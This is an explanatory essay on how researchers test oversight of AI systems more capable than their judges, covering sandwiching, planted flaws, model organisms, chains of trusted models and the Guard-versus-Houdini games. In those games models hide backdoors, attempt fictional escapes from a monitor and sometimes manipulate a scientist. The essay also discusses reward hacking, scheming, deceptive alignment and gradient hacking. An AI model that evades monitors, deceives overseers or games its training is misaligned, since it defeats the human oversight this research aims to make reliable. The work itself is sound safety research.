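Researchers can study part of the problem now by using judges who are weaker than the policy and experts who are stronger. This design is called sandwiching because the policy's ability lies between theirs. Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022. A typical test has four steps.

1. Researchers choose a task that the policy does better than non-experts, but whose results experts can still judge.
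2. Non-experts score the policy's work with the oversight method under test, such as an AI critic, and without any help from experts.
3. Researchers train the policy on those scores.
4. Experts grade the final results, and researchers compare their grades with the non-experts' scores.

The bank could pick branch managers who can't program, have them score code with an AI critic's help, and train the policy on their scores. Suppose the managers then approve 200 of the policy's programs, and senior engineers later find that 30 are bad. If 70 of every 200 programs the managers approve without the critic are bad, the critic has more than halved the share of false approvals. Training the policy on the managers' scores matters because a critic that works on ordinary code may fail on code from a policy that has learned to get past it.

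Bowkis and colleagues recommend tests of this kind for alignment research. They also suggest using completed research projects too recent for a model to have read about. Researchers could give the model the early notes and code, let it continue the work, and compare its conclusions with those of the original project. A model with an earlier knowledge cutoff would give them more projects to choose from.

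Sandwiching measures how well a method makes up for knowledge that experts have and non-experts lack. If the engineers and the managers overlook the same flaw, the test counts a false approval as a success. A method could therefore bring the managers up to the engineers' level without helping anyone catch the flaws that engineers miss, which are the ones that matter when the policy is better than the engineers.

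### Planting flaws on purpose

Researchers can also plant flaws themselves so that they know the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The results would show which kinds of error tend to survive review.

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose engineers plant 50 bugs in the bank's program, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 12 real bugs. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found 80% of the real bugs, so there were about 15 and three are left. But if they have found only 40%, there were 30 and 18 are left. The test can't distinguish between these cases. Trained policies make the second case more likely, because the bugs they leave behind are ones that earlier reviews missed.

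To test their methods against misaligned behaviour, researchers train a model organism, a model deliberately given a known kind of misalignment, and check whether the methods detect or remove it. The sandbagging models and Hacker Opus are examples. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that this is one of the best ways to prepare, because researchers know what is wrong with the model and can tell whether a remedy has worked.

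In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky writes that this would require researchers to predict every dangerous problem that will appear later, reproduce it early, and find a solution that also works on the later version. To illustrate the difficulty, he makes the rough guess that deliberate deception will first appear at a typical point among the alignment problems of superintelligence, in which case about half of them will appear only after it does. He has no data for that guess, but the requirements are reasonable, and researchers can tell only in hindsight whether they predicted every problem.

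### Four games of escape

Another approach is to measure how oversight changes as the gap between policy and judge grows, then extend the trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using games between two language models. One player, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from getting away with something.

They rated the models with the Elo system, which chess players use. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, then

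P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points higher wins ten times out of eleven. Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

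In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer, played by the Houdini. In Debate, two Houdinis argue for different answers and the Guard judges. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a working program and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates what happens over five simulated months.

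| Game | How skill changed with general ability | Oversight success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improved, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The Guard improved, the Houdini did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, the Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Guard improved, the Houdini hardly did | 9.4% |

These success rates are poor, and Engels and colleagues calculate that they fall further as the gap grows. By comparison, US rules require aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour. However, the trends are better for the Guard than step 4 would suggest. In three of the four games, more general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding the working ones.

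The games are only rough stand-ins for real oversight. Many of the backdoors were obvious to people, and a model that can describe an escape may not be able to carry one out. The narrator's habits also influenced Wargames. In 12% of the transcripts, the AI tried to manipulate a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, a persona from a chatbot site. The measure of general ability comes from human votes, and people may vote for pleasing answers as well as intelligent ones. The straight lines describe models from 2025 or earlier, so extending them to superintelligence assumes that no new kind of strategy appears as models improve.

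### The test nobody can run

The decisive test would have a judge score the work of a policy far more capable than any person, on a task where researchers know the right answers. This is possible in a few fields. A game of Go has a clear winner even when the program playing is superhuman, and a computer can check a superhuman proof written in Lean. But fields with such checks do not need a human judge, and results from them may not apply to fields without one.

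The two requirements conflict in a safety assessment, because experts can supply a reliable answer key only for tasks on which the policy has not yet surpassed them. Sandwiching uses a policy weaker than the experts, planted flaws are limited to those that people or existing models can devise, and the games of Engels and colleagues use existing models.

Bowkis and colleagues write that people can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than themselves. Those models also tend to be easy to catch, because they often write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive.

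### Advancing by small steps

Many researchers hope to avoid a large gap. People would check a model only slightly more capable than the last, and each trusted model would help them judge the next. One version of this is Leike's plan to hand over to an AI alignment researcher about as good as people, which OpenAI announced as his team's goal in 2023. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) reports that Carlsmith has also argued that automating alignment research will be crucial to preventing increasingly capable systems from causing great harm.

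In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, an AI researcher as good as they are can too. He expects superintelligence to emerge through small improvements to existing models, so that safeguards can improve alongside them. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading. Some research already has a numerical target, such as the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training. If models lack the taste to choose good projects, they could try many ideas, and people could ask for the most interesting results to be replicated many times.

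Engels and colleagues model the chain by dividing the total gap into equal steps, letting each trusted model act as Guard against the next one, and multiplying the chances of success, because every step has to succeed. Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard but add more games that it can lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating. If a 400-point gap is crossed in a single step, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. With two steps of 200 points, it has a 76% chance of winning each game and a 58% chance of winning both. With ten steps of 40 points, it has an 89% chance of winning each game but only a 31% chance of winning all ten.

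A long chain therefore needs very reliable steps. If each of 20 handovers is sound 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For that chance to reach 95%, each handover would have to be sound about 99.7% of the time. The result depends heavily on whether people can repair failures and whether the failures share a cause.

| Assumption about the 20 handovers | Chance that all are sound |
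|---|---|
| Each is 95% reliable and failures are independent | 36% |
| The same, but people catch and repair 80% of failures before the next handover | 82% |
| Each is 95% reliable, but one mistake with a 4% chance would ruin every handover | 78% |
| Each is 95% reliable, and the only risk is one mistake that would ruin every handover | 95% |
| The first is 95% reliable, each later one is a percentage point less reliable, and failures are independent | 4% |

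Correcting failures between steps makes the process much safer, which is the best argument for going slowly. If people can find most failures while the models are still weak enough to replace, a chain of fairly unreliable steps can be fairly safe.

Shared errors make the whole chain more likely to succeed, because the developer is taking one large risk instead of 20 separate ones. But they also make failures harder to repair, since a checker that shares the mistake won't detect it, and they make a good record less informative. Suppose every model in the chain wrongly treats an honesty test as impossible to fool. Ten passes in a row would then look just as reassuring as ten passes on a sound test. The developer's 95% figure might itself come from that flawed test.

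The last row shows what happens if judging gets harder at each step. Reliability could also rise, if each trusted model is a better judge than the one before. Leike is in effect betting on this, but nobody has data from a real chain to show whether reliability rises or falls.

### How an honest chain can go wrong

Bowkis and colleagues give the most detailed argument that such a chain could fail without anyone noticing. In their chain, human researchers and a model called Agent 0 study how to align the next model, Agent 1, and write its safety assessment. If the assessment is good enough, Agent 1 is deployed and helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the case where everyone believes that the research has succeeded, but the next agent is misaligned. They set aside sabotage by a scheming agent. They also set aside research that fails to find a solution,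 because people would know that it had failed.

In the early stages, people choose what to measure and decide how far the results apply, while agents write code and run experiments. Later, agents also invent the measures, choose the lines of research and assemble the safety assessment. People then review the results, as a funding body does with its grants. If an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty, every later study that optimises against that measure will have the same flaw.

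Reviewers may find such errors harder to spot than those in human research, partly because training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents also produce far more research, so reviewers have less time for each paper. Some arguments may eventually use concepts that people cannot follow.

Even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, people or agents can combine the studies wrongly. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the next agent is honest as if it is scheming. Someone who started at even odds and treated the papers as independent would multiply the odds of honesty by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and conclude that the chance of scheming was about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption, and the results would then look reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming, the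 chance of scheming is about 1 in 11.

The pattern of shared errors can also change suddenly. For example, an agent might learn gradient hacking, or behaving so as to influence its own training. Every study that assumed this was impossible would then fail at once.

The obvious remedies have drawbacks. An agent could select a few key papers for people to study closely, but people would then be trusting its choice. Debate and similar methods can split the assessment into smaller questions, but some of those would still need difficult judgement. No existing protocol has a good way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. Developers could score these studies by how well a second agent predicts the original conclusions from them. People would have less to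 read, but a summary of mistaken research could also score well.

This argument shows how the chain could fail, but not how often it would. Human research has the same weaknesses. Transformer cites a 2006 paper that strengthened the theory that a particular protein causes Alzheimer's disease. Although the paper contained clear evidence of fraud, it was cited thousands of times and influenced the field for nearly 20 years. Unlike the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe, this case began with deliberate deception, but researchers acting in good faith could still spread the error. Transformer adds that automated research could go as far wrong in months.

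A commenter on Leike's essay raised a similar objection, arguing that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another's work, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Replicating a result many times, as Leike suggests, would catch accidental errors but not a misjudgement that the copies share.

Leike's numerical targets are a better answer, though they can also mislead. He reports that misbehaviour in certain staged dilemmas has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that model's good score on such tests did not carry over to very different situations. Researchers could discover this failure because they could still recognise the bad behaviour.

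*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024) questions whether people could safely build an automated researcher. It argues that an AI able to speed up alignment research thirtyfold would have to develop new mathematics, run large experiments and overcome unforeseen obstacles. A system that could do all this would be good at achieving outcomes in general, and therefore dangerous if it had the wrong goals. Leike asks only for a system about as good as his own team, so the objection is weaker against the first automated researcher than against the faster successors it would help build.

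### Whether anything changes at human level

A chain of small steps is most reassuring if passing human level is like any other step, which Irving doubts. He told 80,000 Hours that the evidence for current models' tolerable behaviour comes from training environments where the models are below human level in many ways, so people could understand what they were rewarding. He expects a sharp change beyond human level, whereas Amodei expected good behaviour to carry over.

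Irving describes two possible outcomes. A model that is close enough to good behaviour when it passes human level might supervise its own training well and become better still. If it is not close enough, or if the training method has no stable good outcome, reward hacking could lead to more reward hacking. He sees no strong reason to expect a model that cheats in small ways to become good once it can do something far worse. He says either could happen, so his disagreement with Amodei is partly about how close today's methods get to good behaviour.

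The evidence on both sides comes from systems below human level. Irving's example of Sparrow shows that good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new task, but people could immediately see that its poems were racist. Anthropic's results on teaching Claude to reason about its values support Amodei's view, but those tests also used dilemmas in which people knew the right answer.

In his November 2025 essay, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned but still worries because developers have not yet reached the hard part of oversight. He defines that part as judging systems smarter than the judge, where there is no way to obtain the right answer. Some transcripts were already long enough for AI help to be useful, but people could still understand what the models were doing. The misaligned models that researchers had found were also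 easy to identify, since they wrote down their reasoning.

Hubinger has become less worried that pretraining alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He put the chance at 5–10% in early 2024 and has since lowered it to 1–5%. His main concern is still reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which he gave a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Such tasks reward a model for gaining resources and influence. A model that came to pursue these things for its own purposes could become deceptively aligned, and a score based on results would then not change its goals. Hubinger says there has been too little training of this kind to tell whether he is right.

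He calls automated alignment research a very good plan, but does not think it is a reason for people to leave the hard problems until later. The automated researcher needs aligning too, and people who have not worked on a problem are poorly placed to judge its solutions. A race between companies might also leave too little time.

Leike's January 2026 statement largely agrees with Hubinger's about what remains unsolved. He writes that once people can no longer understand what models do on many tasks, improving alignment would feel like raising a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. Mathematics may be approaching that point. In October 2026, some mathematicians could not understand manuscripts from OpenAI's model, although they could still ask for a Lean proof.

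For work with no such check, Hubinger thinks developers may need to get a training run right without being able to evaluate the resulting model reliably. He expects the strongest evidence for such a run to come from testing the whole procedure on model organisms first. Developers would then be trusting a reward function because it had worked on models that researchers had made misaligned in ways they could measure.
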